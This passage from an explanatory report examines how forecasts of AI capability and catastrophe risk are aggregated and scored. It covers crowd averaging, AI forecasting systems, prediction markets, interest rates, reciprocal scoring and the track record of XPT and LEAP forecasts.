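So training and averaging are partly substitutes, and both mainly reduce noise. For untrained people working alone, the 2021 estimates suggest that removing all noise would lower the Brier score by about 50%, removing all bias would lower it by 33%, and giving them perfect information would lower it by 16%. Even if training and averaging together removed all the noise, about half of the error would remain.

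Some of that remaining error came from overestimating how often things change. The events this group was asked about happened about 19% of the time. The model's estimates imply that untrained people working alone gave them an average chance of about 38%, and trained people about 37%. Someone who always said 19% would have scored about 0.15, slightly better than the roughly 0.16 the untrained crowd's average scored. The superforecasters gave an average of about 21% on a set of questions where change happened 20% of the time, so people can avoid this bias. But the course hardly reduced it, despite its advice to look up similar past cases.

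Recalibration does more to reduce bias. In the 2022 analysis, a formula fitted to past outcomes and applied to the crowd's average reduced bias and noise and raised the measured information. The formula recovers information that the forecasters already had but that averaging had hidden by making the result too cautious. This simple correction did about as well as more complicated methods that also weighted people by their past accuracy. At longer horizons it sometimes added noise, probably because it had been fitted to chance patterns in the data.

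A correction for bias helps only if the bias stays the same. The volunteers overestimated change in world politics, so a formula fitted to their record would lower most forecasts of change. The XPT's superforecasters instead underestimated progress on the four settled AI benchmarks, so the same formula would probably have made those forecasts worse.

Missing information is even harder to correct. One tournament question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without one. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the scale from 0 to 2, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. According to Mellers and colleagues,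 the killing surprised everyone. Averaging can't help with an event nobody expected, and the trained teams did worse here because they had become more confident that nothing would happen.

For longer-range forecasts, Satopää and colleagues recommend giving people relevant base rates to reduce bias and then averaging to reduce noise. Their longest horizon was only 60 days, though, and AI catastrophe has no agreed base rate. The BIN model also assumes that questions are largely independent. That was roughly true of the tournament's mix of questions about bond yields, wars and epidemics, but AI milestones with a common cause would violate it.

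### What AI forecasters add

AI forecasting systems let researchers test the same methods on thousands of forecasts. The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues described in November 2025, gained accuracy from averaging its ten runs and from recalibrating the result. Letting the model search for news and decide what to look up next lowered the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114, a larger improvement than either averaging or recalibration produced.

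A language model improved on the simple mean of the ten forecasts only when it searched for new information. When Alur and colleagues asked the model to read the forecasts and reason its way to a final one, it scored 0.1168, worse than the mean's 0.1140. The model gave too much weight to outliers. The researchers then had it look for disagreements among the forecasts and search for facts to settle them, and they used its answer only when the model was highly confident. This version scored 0.1125.

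The full system scored 0.1076 on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. The median of about eight superforecasters per question scored 0.1110, which was not a statistically significant difference. The system was forecasting events that had already happened, so its searches could have turned up the answers. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained such leaks, but removing the suspicious ones barely changed the score. In a small live test on 64 prediction markets, where leaks were impossible, the system scored 0.100 and the market prices 0.111, a difference that could be due to luck with so few questions.

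The AIA Forecaster did less well on a harder set of 322 market questions about politics, economics and technology, each asked at five dates. It scored 0.126, while the market price scored 0.111. But a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI system, scored 0.106 and beat both. Including the AI system's less accurate forecasts helped because its mistakes were somewhat different from the market's. On an easier set of 76 market questions, where the AI system was clearly more accurate than the market, adding the market price didn't help.

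### Where AI systems stand against superforecasters

AI systems have improved since then. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, extrapolates from Metaculus ratings, which put people and AI systems on the same scale. It puts the best AI systems at about 31 points and top professional forecasters at 36, with AI gaining about 0.9 points a month. If that trend has continued, the best systems should match the professionals around the end of 2026. Several people in the field thought the estimate was already too low for AI systems with good research tools.

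Direct competition between people and AI systems produced similar results. In the roughly 50-question spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, the same system ranked about 40th, so a single ranking depends heavily on luck. In a separate competition on financial questions, Preseen's system beat every human. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the best people and the best AI systems were too close to tell apart, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

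The founder of one AI forecasting startup reported turning $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such profits show that AI forecasts can be good enough to beat other traders. But they are a poor measure of accuracy on any one question, because an AI system can search hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices, which no person has time to do.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public for forecasts. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of these superforecasters also doubted that such a win would mean much.

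Good Judgment objects to how the benchmark compares people with AI systems. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and newer AI systems answer different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sports or financial data, which suit a machine with fast access to figures. And with several AI systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but these are reasonable objections to treating the benchmark as a contest. The Metaculus Cup avoids the first problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time.

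### Whether AI forecasters share errors

An AI system that matches one superforecaster doesn't necessarily add as much to a crowd as another member would. That depends largely on whether its errors differ from the other members' errors. The AIA Forecaster's runs searched independently, yet most of the benefit of averaging 15 runs came from the first five. Averaging more runs couldn't correct the hedging they all shared.

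Different companies' models may also share errors, since they learn from much of the same text. The high correlations Spiro found between older models suggest this, although part of the correlation was unavoidable. The improvement on market prices shows that an AI system's errors can still differ usefully from those of human traders. A crowd of people with one good AI system may therefore gain more from another source of information than from a second, similar AI system.

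Agreement between AI systems is weak evidence that their forecasts are right when nobody can score them soon. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial systems for the chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. The forecasts could be close because both systems used the evidence well, or because both drew on the same articles and made the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten, which supports such a treaty, didn't accept the forecasts, arguing that AI systems have proved themselves mainly on short-range questions about familiar kinds of events. That may be motivated reasoning, but the systems' record on elections and financial markets can't settle whether the objection is right.

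## Prediction markets, and scoring when no outcome can be paid out

If every forecaster in a group makes the same mistake, their average contains it too. A prediction market has an advantage over averaging because anyone who notices the mistake can make money by betting against it. But the bet has to pay out eventually, and most bets on AI catastrophe don't.

### How a price becomes a probability

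Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract that pays $1 on a candidate's victory costs 30 cents, the price corresponds to a chance of about 30%. A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract and pushes the price up by buying, while someone who believes it is 20% sells and pushes the price down.

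Suppose again that ten people give a 90% chance to claims of which only 70% come true. In a market, a trader who knows their record can sell them contracts at 90 cents each and pay out $1 on only 70% of the contracts, for an average gain of 20 cents per contract.

A market's price can be accurate even when most traders are biased, as long as unbiased traders have enough money. Economists call this the marginal trader hypothesis. Berg (2008), in *Results from a dozen years of election futures markets research*, analysed 49 markets on 41 elections in 13 countries. Many traders were too optimistic about their own party, but prices stayed accurate because the traders who set the buying and selling prices were less biased.

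How far one such trader can move the price depends on money. In a standard model, every trader bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which is a cautious rule that avoids ruin. If a trader has wealth w and gives the event a probability p, and a $1 contract costs q, the best number of contracts to buy is:

Contracts = w(p − q) ÷ [q(1 − q)]

A negative number means selling. Since every buyer needs a seller, the numbers must add up to zero across all traders, and that happens only at one price:

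q = (sum of w × p over all traders) ÷ (sum of w over all traders)

The price is therefore an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If nine traders with $100 each put the probability at 90% and one trader with $900 puts it at 70%, the price is 80 cents. As contracts settle, traders with worse beliefs tend to lose money, and their weight shrinks. Cooke's weights also come from past accuracy, and neither system can work until outcomes are known.

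Markets with few traders have a further problem, because someone who wants to correct the price may find nobody to trade with. One solution is a computer program that always offers to buy and sell, at a price that depends on how many contracts it has already sold:

Price of "yes" = e^(y/b) ÷ [e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)]

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts sold, and b sets how slowly the price moves. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) studied markets where b was 250 and contracts paid $100 in play money. The first 100 "yes" contracts moved the price from $50 to about $60.

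### Markets compared with averaged forecasts

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) directly compares markets with averaged forecasts, using data from the IARPA tournament, in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to a market, where they traded with one another, or to "prediction polls", where they stated probabilities and received Brier scores.

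Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But the polls did better than the market when forecasters worked in teams and an algorithm weighted and recalibrated their forecasts. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. This is discouraging for the use of markets on distant events, although even the longest of these questions ran for much less time than a forecast for 2100 would.

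Atanasov and colleagues later added superforecasters and switched to markets with an automated trader, which had proved more accurate in an earlier season, especially on questions that attracted few people. The table gives average Brier scores for 136 questions, on the scale from 0 to 2 that Mellers and colleagues also used:

| | About 400 ordinary forecasters | About 130 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
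| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls with the full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The difference between markets and polls could be due to chance, but using superforecasters improved the score by about 21% on average. A simple mean of the superforecasters' polls scored 15% better than the full algorithm applied to ordinary forecasters. The superforecasters were not randomly assigned to markets or polls, so the comparison between the two systems is less certain for them. Still, choosing accurate forecasters evidently mattered more than choosing between a market and an average.

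All of these traders used play money. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) studied real-money markets, comparing the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket with statistical models based on voter polls. In the US presidential race, both exchanges were more accurate than every model. The markets on individual House districts did worse. They ran for only six days on Kalshi and attracted little money, so traders had little reason to correct a wrong price. A trader who believed the FiveThirtyEight model would have earned 32 cents per dollar by betting against Kalshi's prices on which party would control the House.

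These results show that real-money markets can beat models built on voter surveys, which is an easier test than beating a well-designed average of forecasts. Because a national swing affects many races at once, one election provides fewer independent tests than it has races.

Neither comparison covers markets on AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which studied calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket by subject, put technology launches in an "Other" category. That category held 42.5% of Polymarket's markets, and the comparison between the exchanges excluded it. The harder set of market questions in the AIA Forecaster test included technology, but mixed it with politics and economics.

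A busy market on which company will have the top-ranked model next month resembles the election markets, with many traders and a quick payout. A market on whether AGI will arrive by 2040 looks more like the House district markets, and its traders must wait much longer for a payout. The general evidence therefore suggests that a good record on the first kind of question would give us little reason to trust prices on the second.

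### Why prices fail for distant and rare events

At 4% interest, a guaranteed payment of $1 in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents in 2026, because 1 ÷ 1.04^74 is 0.055. Someone who accepts the XPT experts' 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 should therefore pay at most 0.66 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens.

An analyst could undo this discount by dividing the price by the price of a safe bond that pays on the same date, which gives 12% again (0.66 ÷ 5.5). The more serious problem is that traders must put up money to correct the price and can't use that money until the contract settles.

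Suppose everyone knows that an event has a 1% chance, and an exchange takes full payment in advance without paying interest. Buying "yes" is worthwhile only below 1 cent divided by 1.04^t, where t is the number of years until settlement. Anyone who thinks "yes" is too expensive can buy "no", which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. But "no" is worth buying only below 99 cents divided by 1.04^t, because otherwise a bond earns more. Between these limits, nobody can profit by holding a contract until it settles:

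| Years until settlement | Lowest price of "yes" that can persist | Highest price of "yes" that can persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 10 | 0.68 cents | 33 cents |
| 74 | 0.05 cents | 95 cents |

A ten-year contract on a 1% risk could therefore trade at 20 cents without anyone making a mistake. Traders who expect the price to move before the contract ends can still profit by reselling, but then they are betting on other traders' opinions. The exchange could remove most of the distortion by paying interest on the money it holds.

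Interest doesn't remove the effect of fees. With a fee of 1 cent per contract, nobody would buy "yes" on a 1% risk at any price, because the fee is at least as much as the contract is worth. The XPT superforecasters' 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is a hundred times smaller, so market prices can't usefully distinguish it from zero or from a risk ten times as large.

Wording causes a different kind of error, since traders bet on how a contract will settle, which can differ from what its writer wanted to know. The XPT counted an AI catastrophe only if more than 10% of humans died within five years. If AI killed 1.5% of people every year for 20 years, about a quarter of them would die, but a contract with this wording would settle as "no" because no more than 8% would die in any five-year period.

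Definitions of AGI create similar gaps. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AI to cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. If a system could do every office job at six times the cost of human labour, a contract using this definition would settle as "no", though many people would say AGI had arrived. Looser wording avoids such cases but leads to disputes about who has won.

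### The contract that nobody can collect

Nobody can collect winnings on human extinction. In general, the price of a contract depends on two things:

Price = chance of the event × value today of $1 delivered if the event happens

For extinction, the second factor is zero, so the price falls towards zero whether traders believe the chance is 0.1% or 50%. A contract that pays if humanity survives is worth as much as a safe bond, because it pays in every future where anyone can spend money. Someone who read these prices as probabilities would conclude that the risk was zero.

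Andrews and Farboodi (2026) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that comparing the price with that of a safe bond doesn't help. If two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on futures in which money still has value. The ratio would therefore also leave out a world so rich that nobody needs money.

This also distorts contracts that aren't about extinction. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it does, a 20% chance of killing everyone before the contract pays. Out of 100 possible futures, AGI arrives in 50 and kills everyone in ten of those. Traders care only about the other 90 futures, and AGI arrives in 40 of them. If a dollar is equally valuable in each, the contract costs 44% as much as a safe bond, although the chance of AGI is 50%. The price falls further below traders' real estimate the more dangerous they think AGI is.

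For a catastrophe with survivors, the price could be too high or too low. An extra dollar might be worth more to people who had lost most of what they owned, which would push the price above the probability. But the exchange might have collapsed, or money might have become worthless, which would push the price below it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so nobody can correct the price.

### Interest rates as a forecast

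A loan avoids the problem of collecting a payout after a catastrophe, because the borrower gets the money beforehand. Someone who expects extinction in 10 years should be happy to take a 20-year loan. If many people thought like this, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise.

In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to infer what investors expect from AI. Their starting point was a standard formula:

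r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the growth rate. The term ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, partly because they might be dead by then, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. Expecting a disaster should raise interest rates by raising ρ. Expecting a boom should also raise them, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save.

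With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, if expected growth rises from 2% to 30% a year, the real interest rate rises from 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022, the US real rate for 30-year loans was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either AI would not transform the economy within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and somebody could make a fortune by betting that rates would rise. They thought the market evidence was clearest against AI transforming the economy within ten years.

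The formula can help detect very high risks but is of little use for small ones. A constant yearly chance of extinction raises the interest rate by about the same amount. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years adds about 7 percentage points, which is too much for investors to miss. The XPT experts' 3% chance of extinction through AI by 2100 adds 0.04 points, and the superforecasters' 0.38% adds 0.005. Interest rates move by more than that for many other reasons, so we can't use them to tell which group is closer to the truth.

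Critics also doubt that interest rates would reflect high AI risk. To profit from a bet on rising rates, an investor needs other investors to change their minds while money is still useful. If they do so only when transformative AI arrives, the investor will be either dead or too rich for the profit to matter. Someone who expects AI soon may therefore spend more instead of betting, and one person's spending doesn't move interest rates. Chow and colleagues would reply that investors who expect others to change their minds earlier can still make money.

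Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects to the claim about growth because growth can mean better products as well as more of the same ones. If a dollar will buy far better things in the future, such as a cure for ageing, people may want to save more now, and interest rates could fall as AGI approaches.

If the gains from AI went to only a few people, everyone else would have good reason to save, which would push interest rates down. Chow and colleagues answer that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the spending plans of the newly rich would still raise rates. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

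Later data are hard to reconcile with the simple argument. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Interest rates on long-term bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall occurred mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

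The standard theory implies that each release made investors expect less growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless wealth. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average fall corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. If such drops had lasted and added up over 30 releases, investors would have had to start with a chance of about 3% a year, much higher than most forecasters' estimates. This makes it doubtful that extinction risk explains the whole effect.

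Other explanations don't require pessimism about growth. AI may shift wealth to people who save a lot and want safe assets. Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI progress improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. The type of model may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) built on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's work and found that rates fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

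Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Government bonds have no direct connection to AI, so the fall in rates suggests that investors take AI seriously. But the fall could reflect less fear of extinction, lower expectations of growth or more demand for safe assets, so it doesn't provide a probability of catastrophe.

### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to pay people for predicting one another's forecasts, which doesn't require waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with good records into two separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group, and those who come closest win the most money.

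Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. With no effort they could say zero, after a quick search they could say 100 million, and after serious work they would each arrive at 500 million. If all three say zero, they win, and nobody gains by changing their answer. The same is true of the other two numbers, so the rule itself doesn't favour the careful answer.

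Karger and colleagues add an assumption to break the tie. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they can win only by saying 500 million, which they can find by doing the work themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the meeting point for people who expect one another to aim for accuracy.

There is a more general version of the argument. Suppose a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. With squared penalties for missing either target, the best forecast is:

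Forecast = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π)

In the model, everyone receives separate evidence that is correct on average. Each forecaster's best guess of the others' average is therefore their own estimate of the truth, so they should report that estimate. A larger prize makes it worth gathering better evidence.

But the argument depends on the evidence being correct on average. If everyone's evidence points to a risk that is ten times too low, they will all expect the others to report that number, report it themselves, and collect the prize. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating a shared error, whereas a market that settles would reward them for betting against it.

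It can also suppress knowledge that only a few people have. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to think a risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 1%. A forecaster who cares only about the prize should answer 1%, and one who cares equally about the prize and the truth should answer 5.5%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering the same fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This works for a fact reported in a foreign-language news article, but less well for a judgement that takes years of technical experience, because everyone without that experience will miss it.

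The other dangers are laziness and cheating. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance. The proposed safeguards include anonymous teams, more than two groups, and prizes for well-argued explanations.

### Testing the rule on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested their method on ten questions about outcomes on June 30, less than four weeks away, such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, one competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and one was awarded prizes by lottery. The table shows the median person's error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower numbers are better.

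| | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the panel were as accurate as people who tried to match reality on the main measure, and slightly but significantly less accurate on the other. Both groups clearly beat the lottery group, so reciprocal scoring seems to make people try harder.

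However, the experiment tested an easier problem than the one the method is meant to solve. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would soon settle, so anyone trying to match their forecasts was indirectly trying to predict the outcome. A question about 2100 won't settle soon enough to reward the panel for accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that two groups who only predict each other will end up near the right answer.

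Karger and colleagues also used the method to forecast how many Covid deaths various US policies would prevent. Ordinary conditional forecasts are misleading here. A government is most likely to require masks when many people are dying, so forecasters may predict more deaths with a mask rule than without one, even if they think masks save lives. The researchers therefore asked what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. A market couldn't pay out on this question, because nobody can observe both the world with the policy and the world without it. Forecasts of how much a safety law would reduce the risk from AI have the same problem.

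### Reciprocal scoring in the XPT

In 2022, Karger and colleagues recommended reciprocal scoring for existential risk, and the XPT used it for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, those who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

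Hadshar reports that the best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median chance of 0.088%, much lower than the 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of the experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts. For AI catastrophe by 2100, the top superforecasters' median was only slightly lower than that of all superforecasters, at 1.82% compared with 2.13%, while the top experts gave 3% and all experts 12%.

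If people who understand others' views are also better at forecasting the world, this is a reason to lower the estimates. Hadshar cites evidence that the two skills are correlated for short-range questions, but there is no such evidence for long-range ones. The top fifth of the experts was also just five people, so their median is one person's answer.

The scores may also reflect how well forecasters know one another. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so someone who knows what the community thinks will score well even if the community is wrong.

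Acquaintance doesn't explain everything, because the top superforecasters' own estimates of extinction risk were well below their group's median. They apparently understood that others were more worried than they were. Understanding what others believe is a real skill, but people can have it whether their own estimate is too low, too high or correct.

A question's format can produce a shared error that reciprocal scoring can't detect. In a survey of the public connected with the XPT, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. The two sets of estimates can't both be right, yet people who saw the same format could have predicted one another's answers quite well. The effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more experience with probabilities, but nobody had measured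 it for them.

### Settlement by a later vote

The LEAP survey has its panel vote later on what happened, a method between a market and reciprocal scoring. This helps with questions that have no clear test, such as whether AI progress has been fast. The panelists will have seen the progress they are judging by the time they vote, so their answers are connected to events in a way that forecasts for 2100 are not.

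The institute's report misinterpreted the answers to one of these questions, an error that the blogger titotal explained in 2025 after another forum user had spotted it. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report presented this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance that the world would be closest to that scenario.

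A share of votes is not a probability. Consider an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, that about 86% of the panel will vote "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will do so if it doesn't. The expected share is:

0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

LEAP scored answers by their squared error, so this expert should answer 35%, despite believing the chance of rapid progress is 23%. If LEAP had used absolute error instead, the best answer would have been 20%.

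A footnote in the report described a third question, about the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't, should answer 36%. Because the report mixed up the three questions, titotal suspected that many participants had too, and at least one superforecaster admitted to it. The 23% is therefore hard to interpret, even though the report now describes it correctly.

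The institute corrected the wording, and the report now gives the 23% as a predicted share of the panel. It also defended the use of votes, arguing that without them there would be no agreed way to score such forecasts in 2030, and that an expert who will always say "rapid" can still make a useful prediction about everyone else. It added that the report's main findings had other support, and titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate them.

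titotal's proposed remedy was to ask experts directly for the probability of each scenario and then ask separately how the panel would vote. The direct question shows what people believe, and the question about the vote can be scored. With only the latter, an expert who expects rapid progress and trusts the panel can give the same answer as one who thinks the panel votes at random.

In a LEAP question from spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided confusing a share with a probability by asking for the chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Such a vote can settle whether AGI has arrived, because the panelists will be able to try the systems, but it can't settle whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.4% or 12%. If no catastrophe has happened by 2050, panelists who vote on that chance then will still be giving opinions about a risk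 that none of them has observed.

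## How aggregated forecasts of AI capability turned out

Forecasts of AI capability are easier to score than forecasts of AI risk, because anyone can check whether an AI system has reached a milestone such as gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Groups have forecast such milestones since at least 2021, and enough of the questions have been resolved to show which errors averaging removed.

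The first aggregated forecasts did poorly. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores through the forecasting platform Hypermind, and he reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the combined forecast was that the best system would solve 12.7% of problems by June 2022, but the best system solved 50.3%. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the combined forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. But the group overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to deliberate manipulation.

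Steinhardt compared five forecasts of AI capability for June 2023. The Metaculus community did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt's own forecast, and both were well calibrated. The XPT's experts came third, its superforecasters fourth, and the Hypermind group last. Four of the five forecasts were aggregates, so aggregation alone doesn't explain which ones did well. The Hypermind group made its forecast in 2021, while the others made theirs in 2022, when the best AI systems were more capable and June 2023 was closer.

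### The XPT's settled questions

The XPT asked 172 questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 that settled first, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which is roughly the difference between an average performer and someone who beats five people out of six. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

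The institute also tested two simple rules, one that always forecasts no change and one that continues the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule, even though the XPT took months of work by 169 people and continuing a trend takes a few minutes. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

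The median forecasts about AI were far too low. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to results AI systems later achieved. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The Olympiad question was about gold-medal performance, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The last row treats each number as a yes-or-no forecast.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
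| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | 17.2% |
| Brier score | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Averaging the two groups' forecasts improved the Brier score only slightly, from 0.701 (the average of their separate scores) to 0.695, because both groups were wrong in the same direction. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

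The experts did better than the superforecasters here, but this may be because they expected faster progress in their own field than outsiders did, not because they understood AI better. That could also explain the climate technology forecasts, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

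### Mathematics and the LEAP panel

LEAP's panelists made their forecasts three years later, when the misses on MATH and the Olympiad were already known. In August and September 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute set a $1 million prize for each of these seven mathematical problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

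A question about solving the problem can settle once a proof has been checked, but one about winning the prize would stay open longer because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding it. The panel's question was about solving the problem, and it required only substantial help from AI.

When a single event forecast at 10% happens, it is weak evidence of a mistake, because one in ten such events should happen. But other forecasters were at least as surprised. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who writes about AI, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

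Todd compared other LEAP forecasts with the results available by October 2026. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
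| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so this isn't a complete assessment of the panel's accuracy. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

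### A forecast that outlasted its yardstick

LEAP also asked about time horizons, a measure of AI ability from the evaluation group METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long human experts take to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks. It then fits a curve to each AI system's results, which can be written as:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^k]

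Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the system has an 80% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, and an AI system usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person.

In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so almost all of the progress that the experts had expected by December had already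 happened.

AI progress since then is much harder to gauge. METR had added no newer model to its page by August, and it warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) discusses an unofficial reconstruction, based on other benchmarks, that puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. That is almost eight times the panel's median, but it is extrapolated rather than measured.

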